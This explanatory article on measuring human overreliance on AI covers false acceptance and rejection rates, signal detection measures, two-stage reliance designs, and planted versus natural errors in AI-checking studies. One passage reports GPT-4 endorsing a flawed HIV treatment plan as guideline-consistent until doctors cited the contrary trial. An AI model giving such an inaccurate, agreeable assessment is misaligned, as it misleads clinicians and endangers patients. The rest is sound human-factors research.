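# Measuring whether wrong AI outputs are accepted, acted on and detected late

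## How a wrong AI answer becomes a consequence

Developers measure an AI system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, by testing it on questions whose answers they already know. This rate doesn't measure the consequences of an error, which depend on whether people believe the wrong answer, whether they act on it, and how long it takes someone to notice. For example, a nurse who spots a wrong drug dose on the screen loses a minute, but the same dose can injure a patient if staff copy it into a chart and give it for two weeks.

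Researchers were studying these later steps before chatbots existed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this work through psychology, management science and research on human–computer interaction, and argue that the older measures only partly fit language models.

### The chain from output to correction

The path from a wrong output to its consequences has six steps. The system produces the output, a person sees it, and that person accepts it, either by adopting it as their own answer or by letting it pass. Someone then acts on it by sending the letter, ordering the drug or merging the code. Later someone detects the error, and finally someone corrects it, along with its consequences if that is still possible.

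A wrong answer can stop at almost any point in this chain. Nobody may read it, a reader may reject it, or a reader may accept it and file it without acting on it. Sometimes people detect the error before anyone acts on it, in which case it does little harm, but they may also never detect it. Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected, because the person who spots a false figure in a report may not know where else it appears.

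Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, measures only the first step, in which the system produces a wrong answer. A system that is 90% accurate will give about 100 wrong answers in 1,000 if the questions resemble those in the test. Readers might accept 5 of those 100 or 95 of them, and the system's accuracy would be 90% either way.

Halving a system's errors may not halve the harm, because the later steps may not run at constant rates. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the mistakes of more capable systems are harder to detect because the outputs look more convincing. If so, a better system would make fewer errors, but people would catch a smaller share of them. This is an argument, not a measurement, and it doesn't establish which effect is larger.

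*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), an article for infectious-disease doctors, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants followed in 10%. These figures measure acceptance and action respectively, and neither depends on how often the software misreads a recording. The article's one-sentence summary doesn't make clear whether the 10% is a share of all the mislabelled recordings or only of the accepted ones. If it is a share of the accepted ones, about 2.5% of all mislabelled recordings led to unnecessary treatment, so a rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

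### Ground truth and human review

People can call an output wrong only by comparing it with ground truth, an independently established right answer, and that independence is hard to achieve. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan called for HIV drugs within two weeks of starting antifungal treatment, although a randomised trial had found that starting them so early raises mortality. When the doctors gave the plan to GPT-4, a stronger model, for checking, its response described the plan as comprehensive and in line with clinical guidelines. GPT-4 corrected this assessment only after the doctors brought up the trial. Current systems may well handle this question, but a second opinion from a similar system would still not be ground truth, whereas the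 trial is much closer to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures depend on answers being simply right or wrong, with the right one known, and that open-ended tasks rarely meet this condition. Measures built on ground truth work for factual questions, diagnoses and much computer code, but they work badly for advice on whether to leave a job. For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging outcomes, which for advice or planning may mean waiting days or weeks to see whether the user reached their goal.

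The common safeguard against wrong outputs is human review, in which a person reads the output and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. Its weak point is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita observe that as AI systems have spread, so have incidents in which a system failed and its human users did not recognise or correct the failure. Automation bias can cause overreliance, which means relying on an AI system where it is wrong, but so can haste or a heavy workload. An observer who knows which outputs are wrong can count cases of overreliance without knowing their cause.

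### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias grew out of work on cockpits and control rooms. In the 1990s psychologists working with NASA found that computerised aids, installed to reduce human error, also made new errors possible. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

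Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events during the session. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could have avoided all of these errors by checking the gauges and map.

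Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students without it. Those totals might justify installing the aid, but they don't show where the errors fell. By subtraction, students without the aid made about 16 errors each, nearly all on ordinary events that the aid would have handled correctly. Students with the aid made about 11 each, more than half of them on the twelve events where the aid had failed.

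Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Showing a "verify" prompt beside each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

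These were students on a laboratory task with little at stake, but professionals may not do better. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency, meaning lax monitoring of an aid that usually works, in both experts and beginners when they had several tasks to attend to at once. It also found that simple practice did not remove the complacency.

Schwartz and colleagues expect language models' written answers to lead doctors into both kinds of error. An error of commission would be starting HIV drugs too early on a model's advice. An error of omission would occur if a model did not recommend removing a catheter from a patient with a fungal bloodstream infection and the doctor did not think of it. Omissions are harder to count because an assessor can mark a false sentence in the answer itself, but needs a list of what a complete answer would have contained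 to identify what is missing.

In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, a master's thesis on aviation incidents, Alexander (1998) observed that most safety work had focused on preventing errors, with less attention to helping people detect them in time to avoid the consequences.

### Trust and reliance

Trust in a system is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure. It is roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance, which people often confuse with trust, is behaviour, so measuring it requires a record of what people did with the system's outputs.

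Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but so do other things. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review, argue that trust guides reliance most when people cannot fully understand the automation, which is the case for nearly everyone who uses a language model. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two most cited definitions of trust, proposes that people form an intention by weighing their trust against perceived risk. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the wish to save time or reduce workload can still affect what people then do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, add that a person who has little trust in a system may still have to rely on it.

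In the flight-simulator experiment, students' stated trust in the aid was a poor guide to how they had used it. Afterwards, the aided students put the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% on average, when the true figure was 94%, yet they had followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. A survey alone would have made them look healthily sceptical. The students who believed most strongly that the aid improved their accuracy also tended to make more errors, so trust is worth studying as a cause of overreliance, but a trust score cannot replace a count of what people accepted.

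People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Dividing reliance into acceptance and rejection is a simplification, as Lee and See say of their own account, because reliance comes in degrees. For example, a reader may keep two paragraphs of an AI-written draft and delete the third.

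### An invented example

In this invented example, an office uses an AI system to draft answers to 1,000 enquiries. We stipulate that 900 of the drafts are correct and 100 are wrong. Human reviewers read every draft and accept or reject it as a whole.

| What happens | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system drafts | 100 | 900 |
| Reviewers accept | 60 | 855 |
| Reviewers reject | 40 | 45 |
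| Accepted answers that lead to an action | 45 | not counted |
| Someone finds the error on day 5 | 9 | – |
| Someone finds the error on day 20 | 9 | – |
| Someone finds the error on day 60 | 9 | – |
| Error still unfound on day 90 | 18 | – |

Days are counted from the action in each case. Of the 60 wrong answers that reviewers accept, 45 lead to an action and 15 do not. Reviewers also reject 45 correct answers, and it is a coincidence that the two numbers match.

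Suppose the office reports only final accuracy, the share of drafts on which the reviewer made the right decision. Reviewers correctly accepted 855 drafts and correctly rejected 40, so final accuracy is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. Without any review, the office would have passed every draft and been right on 900. By this measure the review did slightly worse than no review, although it stopped 40 wrong answers. It also rejected 45 correct drafts, and final accuracy gives a rejected correct draft the same weight as a stopped wrong answer. In most offices the two are not equal, because a rejected correct draft takes someone time to rewrite, while a wrong answer that goes out may do much more harm.

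The same 89.5% could come from an office with hardly any review or from one with strict and rather wasteful review. Reviewers who accepted all 100 wrong answers and rejected only 5 correct ones would be right 895 times, as would reviewers who rejected 95 of the wrong answers and 100 correct ones.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. The review points out that this measure does not show whether people relied on the AI system in the right places. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans for torn ligaments, and AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which cannot be seen from the accuracy figure alone and which they could then reduce by adjusting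 the model.

Final accuracy also leaves out everything that happens after the reviewer decides. In the invented office it would be 89.5% whether all 45 actions on wrong answers were discovered the next morning or none ever were. The office's own records would not fully show this either. On day 90, its staff know about 85 rejected drafts, but not that 45 of them were correct. They also know about 27 errors that were discovered after someone had acted on them. They do not know about the 15 wrong answers that were accepted but have not been used, or the 18 that people have acted on and nobody has yet questioned. The time needed to find those 18 is known only to be more than 90 days.

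## Measuring whether a wrong answer is accepted

To measure acceptance, researchers compare AI answers with ground truth, show them to people, and record whether people adopt or reject each one. They then divide one count by another. Several of these measures have similar names but different denominators, so the same reviewers can look careless on one measure and careful on another.

### False acceptance and false rejection

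The agreement fraction is the share of people's final answers that match the AI system's. Reviewers in the invented office accepted 60 wrong drafts and 855 correct ones:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers = 915 ÷ 1,000 = 91.5%

A high agreement fraction could mean that people accept too many wrong answers, or just that the system is usually right. Separating these possibilities takes two rates, each with its own denominator:

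False acceptance rate = wrong AI answers that people accept ÷ all wrong AI answers = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

False rejection rate = correct AI answers that people reject ÷ all correct AI answers = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%

The false acceptance rate is different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 60 out of 915, or about 6.6%. That share matters to the people who receive the office's letters, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewers catch errors, because it would fall if the AI system improved and the reviewers didn't.

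Researchers need both rates because reviewers could reduce false acceptance to zero by rejecting every draft. Combining the rates into one score can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This score combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore did not help people catch more errors, and the paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

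### Sensitivity and criterion

The number of wrong answers a reviewer accepts depends on how well they can tell wrong answers from correct ones and how readily they accept an answer when unsure. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, estimates the two separately.

The theory models an observer who reports a signal when the evidence for it passes a threshold. In the office, the signal is an error, and the reviewer reports it by rejecting the draft. Suppose every draft makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

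Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion that wrong drafts arouse and the average for correct drafts, measured in units of their spread. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the usual formulas, which need only a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F. Here H is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers reject (40%), and F is the share of correct drafts that they reject (5%). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, which is −0.253 for 40% and −1.645 for 5%.

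d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.39

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (−0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.95

A d′ of zero would mean that reviewers could not tell wrong drafts from correct ones. The positive c means that the reviewers lean towards accepting drafts and reject one only when they strongly suspect it is wrong. A researcher who counted accepting a correct draft as a hit would get the same d′ but a c of −0.95, so a reported c is hard to interpret without knowing which response was counted as a hit.

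Suppose the office warns its reviewers about errors, and they become more suspicious of every draft without getting better at telling which ones are wrong. If c falls to 0 and d′ stays at 1.39, they will catch about 76 of the 100 wrong drafts, and the false acceptance rate will drop from 60% to 24%, but they will also reject about 219 of the 900 correct drafts. If training raised d′ to 2.39 instead, they could catch about 77 wrong drafts while still rejecting only 45 correct ones.

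These formulas fail when a person catches all of the errors or none of them, because z is then infinite. This happens often in experiments that show each participant only a few wrong answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. A reviewer who caught none of six errors would get a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7%, which is usable but very rough. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for wrong and correct drafts, which is impossible to test with only one pair of rates.

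Leaning towards acceptance can be sensible when errors are rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how to calculate the criterion with the highest expected value from the frequency of the signal, the observer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If we count only the costs of the two kinds of mistake, the standard calculation for the office is:

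Best c = ln[(900 ÷ 100) × (cost of rejecting a correct draft ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)] ÷ d′

If accepting a wrong draft does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion is about 1.58, so the reviewers should reject even fewer drafts than they do. Their actual criterion of 0.95 is best if accepting a wrong draft does about 2.4 times as much harm. If it does ten times as much, they should reject more than a quarter of the correct drafts to catch about 78% of the wrong ones. A false acceptance rate of 60% may therefore be too high for an office that handles medical enquiries but reasonable for one that handles parking permits.

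### Adding people's first answers

None of these counts show what the reviewers would have answered without the AI system. In a one-stage design, people see the AI output before they answer, so the study never records their own judgment. In a two-stage design, people answer first, then see the AI output and may revise their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used two or more stages and 4 used one stage. Some used both designs.

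Suppose the invented office runs a two-stage trial on the same 1,000 enquiries. For simplicity, each enquiry is a yes-or-no question, so a reviewer who rejects the AI system's answer gives the opposite one. The AI was wrong in 100 cases. Reviewers were right at first in 50 of these and kept the right answer in 30. In the other 50, they made the same mistake as the AI at first and accepted its answer in 40. Where the AI was right, reviewers were wrong at first in 200 cases and switched to the right answer in 170.

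With two possible answers at each step, there are eight combinations of first answer, AI answer and final answer. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of reliance, which label these combinations differently:

| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | Cases in the office | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
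| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 10 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 170 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
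| Right | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 685 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the person's first answer, so over-reliance corresponds to false acceptance and under-reliance to false rejection. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels only the cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, because only then did the person have to choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

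The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, concerns how technology influences the person. In its terms, "beneficial" or "detrimental" means that the final answer was right or wrong, and the noun that follows, such as "over-reliance", describes how the person treated the AI's advice. A reviewer who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the traditional view calls appropriate. Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

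First answers make several further measures possible. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer:

Switch fraction = first answers that people change to the AI's ÷ first answers that differ from the AI's = 190 ÷ 250 = 76%

When answers are numbers, people may move only part of the way towards the AI's estimate. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

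Weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the AI's estimate

Someone who first estimates 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. (The appendix to the review prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped.) The weight is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the person's first estimate. Like the switch fraction, it rises whether people move towards good or bad advice, so researchers studying false acceptance must calculate it separately for wrong advice.

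The two measures from Schemmer and colleagues do take correctness into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out how to count them case by case:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people change to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer is wrong and the AI is right = 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep against a wrong AI answer ÷ all cases where the first answer is right and the AI is wrong = 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60

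By these measures, the reviewers made good use of the AI's right answers but gave up 40% of their own right answers when the AI contradicted them. Both measures are needed because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that pointed only to features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

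Raees and Papangelis counted how many of the 22 studies used each measure:

| Measure | Studies | Value in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 13 | 60%, as a false acceptance rate |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 0.85 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 0.60 |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 5%, as a false rejection rate |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | 91.5% |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 | 76% |
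| Accuracy where the first answer and the AI's differed | 5 | 80% |
| Weight of advice | 1 | Only for numerical answers |

(The review's text gives 8 studies for the switch fraction, but its list contains 7.) Five of the 13 studies that measured over-reliance did not measure under-reliance. In these studies, a fall in over-reliance could mean that people became more reluctant to follow any advice.

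Studies also use different denominators to calculate "over-reliance". The appendix to the review defines it as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones on the AI's advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For the office this is 20 ÷ 250, or 8%. Dividing the same 20 cases by the 50 in which the reviewer was right and the AI wrong gives 40%. The false acceptance rate, which counts all 60 accepted errors, is 60%. All three figures describe the same reviewers on the same day, so comparing over-reliance across studies is meaningless without checking how each study calculated it.

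### Coincidence and commitment

Someone who agrees with a wrong AI answer may not have been influenced by it. In the office, 40 of the 60 accepted errors matched a mistake the reviewer had already made, and only 20 replaced a right answer. Raees and Papangelis report that Schemmer and colleagues consider this a major disadvantage of the traditional measures, which cannot distinguish a judgment about the AI's answer from an overlap between two opinions.

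Which errors to count depends on the question. A count of consequences should include all 60 accepted errors, because an enquirer who receives a wrong letter is no better off if the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. To estimate how many errors the AI caused, it makes more sense to start from the 20 that replaced a right answer. Even that number may be too low, because when the reviewer and the AI were both wrong at first, the AI's answer may have confirmed a mistake that the reviewer would otherwise have noticed. Measuring this effect would take a comparison group that reconsidered its first answers without seeing any AI output.

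One-stage experiments can partly make up for the missing first answers with a control group that works without AI. With the office's numbers, the control group would be right on about 50 of the 100 questions that the AI gets wrong, and reviewers who saw the AI's answers would be right on 40. This comparison shows a net loss of 10 right answers. Only the two-stage design would show that reviewers abandoned 20 right answers and moved from wrong to right on 10 other questions after seeing the AI's draft.

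However, asking people to answer first may change what they do next. Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, and people who use AI at work rarely write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When correct AI advice contradicted people's initial judgment, they adopted it 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong and their initial answer was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. These people were much less willing to change their answers than the reviewers in the invented office, but we can't tell from these figures whether that was because they had committed to an answer first.

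Fogliato and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and another made a prediction first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which of its predictions to follow.

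In a two-stage experiment, participants answer once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. The false acceptance rate from such an experiment may be wrong for a workplace where people see the AI's answer straight away. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some participants to a one-stage version and comparing the rates, since measuring false acceptance doesn't require a first answer. They can then use the two-stage group to learn how many acceptances replaced a right answer.

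### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. When reviewers in the office disagreed with the AI, it was right in 200 of 250 cases. Suppose a reviewer knows this, but nothing in the drafts helps her tell when the AI is right. She will get the most right answers by switching to the AI's answer every time. Her relative self-reliance will then be zero, and under the traditional view she will have over-relied each time the AI was wrong, although she could not have chosen a better policy.

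Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The calculation starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It then requires four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available clues to choose between the two answers in each case.
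- The *restricted benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
- The *observed score* is what the real people achieved.

Reliance loss, the gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark, is how much the score falls because people follow the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, the gap between the restricted benchmark and the observed score, is how much it falls because they follow the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which expresses each as a share of what people could have gained by combining their own judgment with the AI's.

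We can try this on the office's 250 disagreements, if we assume that the drafts contain enough clues for an ideal reviewer to choose correctly every time. The benchmark is then 250 right answers, and the baseline, always following the AI, is 200. The reviewers followed the AI 190 times. An ideal reviewer who also followed it 190 times would do so only where it was right, and would keep their own answer in the other 60 cases and be right in 50 of them, so the restricted benchmark is 240. The real reviewers were right 200 times, so reliance loss is (250 − 240) ÷ 50, or 20%, and discrimination loss is (240 − 200) ÷ 50, or 80%.

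On this account, the reviewers followed the AI slightly too rarely, 76% of the time against an ideal of 80%, even though they accepted 60% of its errors. Making them more suspicious of the AI overall would be the wrong remedy, because their main problem was that they misjudged which of its outputs to doubt.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about clues. If the drafts contained none, the benchmark would fall to 200, the same as the baseline, and choosing case by case would gain nothing. Researchers rarely know how much an ideal reader could have seen in a text. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which treats the clues in each case as decisive, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together.

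They applied the method to an experiment on law-school admission questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Such an experiment is a poor test of whether people can combine their judgment with an AI system's.

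I think this is a convincing objection to calling every accepted error a mistake in judgment.

The false acceptance rate is still needed, because an arrangement that produces the most right answers can still let many wrong ones through. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI system answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice.

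The arrangement ranked higher because the AI was right 77% of the time, so there were more right answers to accept than wrong ones to reject. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, the ranking could reverse. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this by scoring each outcome by how much harm or good it does, but it still needs a first answer and a choice between only two options.

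### Multiple options and long text

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still be wrong. A 2021 experiment, one of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis, therefore sorted responses to wrong AI suggestions into three groups: the person followed the error, made a different error, or answered correctly. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. When a simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient and explained its suggestion, participants followed it in 64% of cases, picked another wrong ingredient in 27% and picked the right one in 8%.

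Other participants had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. When the suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 48% of cases, made a different error in 26% and were right in 27%. The share of other errors hardly changed, so almost all of the drop in following came from people answering correctly instead. Someone who measured only the false acceptance rate would have seen the drop, but not whether people had replaced the AI's mistakes with their own. Participants without AI help were right about half the time on the same meals, so when the AI was wrong, even the groups with these extra steps did worse than people working alone.

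Long text is harder to score because one answer may contain dozens of claims, and readers may treat each one differently. The usual solution is to score each claim separately. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 participants who used a chatbot that gave planted errors. In one task they summarised a 700-word scientific article, with 11 errors in the chatbot's version, and in another they planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20. For both tasks the measure was:

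Share of errors retained = planted errors in the participant's final text ÷ all planted errors

This is close to a false acceptance rate for claims, but a low score doesn't always mean careful reading. A participant who writes a short summary will leave out some errors without noticing them. Researchers could record whether the participant kept, corrected, replaced or deleted each error, although a deletion doesn't show whether the person knew the claim was wrong. In the trip-planning task, the chatbot gave its planted errors when participants asked about the relevant topics, so someone who asked few questions may never have seen many of them. Dividing by the number of errors each participant saw would solve this problem.

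Scoring is also less certain than for yes-or-no questions. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the errors that remained in the itineraries, so any mistakes it made would have affected the scores.

In a third task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival. Liu and colleagues compared how far each person's ranking was from an expert ranking with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest became 1. The chatbot harmed the ranking of a person who scores 0 less, or helped it more, than anyone else's, but that person may still have accepted some errors. Scores from two groups with different extremes are not comparable.

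Liu and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell considered reliance from blind compliance by looking only at final results. They therefore recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting, and found that people who relied heavily on AI tended to paste long passages repeatedly without editing them. Such records can suggest how people came to accept an error, but researchers still need to count accepted errors to know which patterns matter.

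A text can also give a wrong reason for a right conclusion. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends the appropriateness view to cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. If a reader accepts a correct diagnosis and a false account of its cause, researchers who score only the diagnosis will record a success and miss the false acceptance that they would find by scoring each claim.

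Ibrahim and colleagues use a definition of overreliance that also includes delegating a task to an AI system when it is undesirable to do so. Some overreliance of this kind involves no identifiable wrong claim, so a false acceptance rate cannot count it.

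## Planted errors and natural errors

To calculate a false acceptance rate, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. They can plant errors in correct outputs, collect questions that the AI system answers wrongly, or check the system's ordinary work against ground truth. The choice matters because the same reviewers can accept far more errors from one set than from another.

### Three sources of wrong outputs

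Planting errors gives researchers the most control. They start with a correct text, choose how many errors to add and how serious to make them, and record where each one is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, planted errors at three levels from subtle to blatant. It spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy had an unusual number of mistakes. The test estimates how often the AI reviewers catch the kinds of errors that were planted, but the paper notes that these may not match the errors that occur naturally.

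Texts also contain errors that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reports an experiment with 150 planted errors, counts a correct report of a pre-existing error as a false positive. This scoring can make a thorough reviewer look prone to false alarms.

Choosing questions that the AI system gets wrong gives researchers natural errors without a long search. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a consulting task that looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled badly. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also had an overview of how to prompt it. These figures estimate what happens when people use the system on such a task, but not how often such tasks come up at work. A question that the AI gets wrong may also be harder than average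 for the person checking the answer.

Selection also depends on a reliable test of which outputs are wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review code that describes electronic circuits. Most of the faulty code came from other AI models and had failed a simulation test. On inspection, six of the 120 "faulty" pieces worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. The reviewers had rightly accepted these six, which accounted for half of all the bugs they had apparently missed.

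An audit of ordinary work estimates how often natural errors occur and what kinds they are, but the result depends on how strict the auditor is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same 142 consultations. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 passed a filter for importance. A panel of AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. When Fox and colleagues changed only a reviewing model's instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

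A physician co-author reviewed a sample of items without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed, and judged 20 of the 21 confirmed items and all nine rejected items to be genuine errors. The nine rejected items came from those the panel had rated important. The strict count therefore contains few false alarms but leaves out some real errors.

The invented office could audit a random fifth of its 915 accepted drafts. Those 183 drafts would contain about 12 of the 60 accepted errors, and multiplying 12 by five would give the right total. But by chance the sample might contain 6 or 18 errors, which would make the estimate 30 or 90.

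### Estimating the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong. The office's reviewers caught 40 of 100 wrong drafts, a rate of 40%. With planted errors, the calculation is:

Catch rate = planted errors that the reviewer finds ÷ all planted errors

When people accept or reject whole outputs, the catch rate is 100% minus the false acceptance rate, provided any rejection counts as a catch. But a reviewer can reject a wrong output for a bad reason. One of the models Mahmud tested, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty circuits as faulty but identified the actual fault in only 41% of them. Researchers therefore need to decide whether a reviewer must point to the error to get credit for catching it.

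Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a GPT-5-based checker to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers. To estimate its catch rate, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60% of these 90 mistakes, averaged over three runs. With so few planted mistakes, chance alone could make this figure about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

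They also ran the checker on real papers and examined 316 of its flags by hand. They confirmed 263 as mistakes, or 83.2%. This figure is the checker's precision:

Precision = flags that turn out to be real errors ÷ all flags

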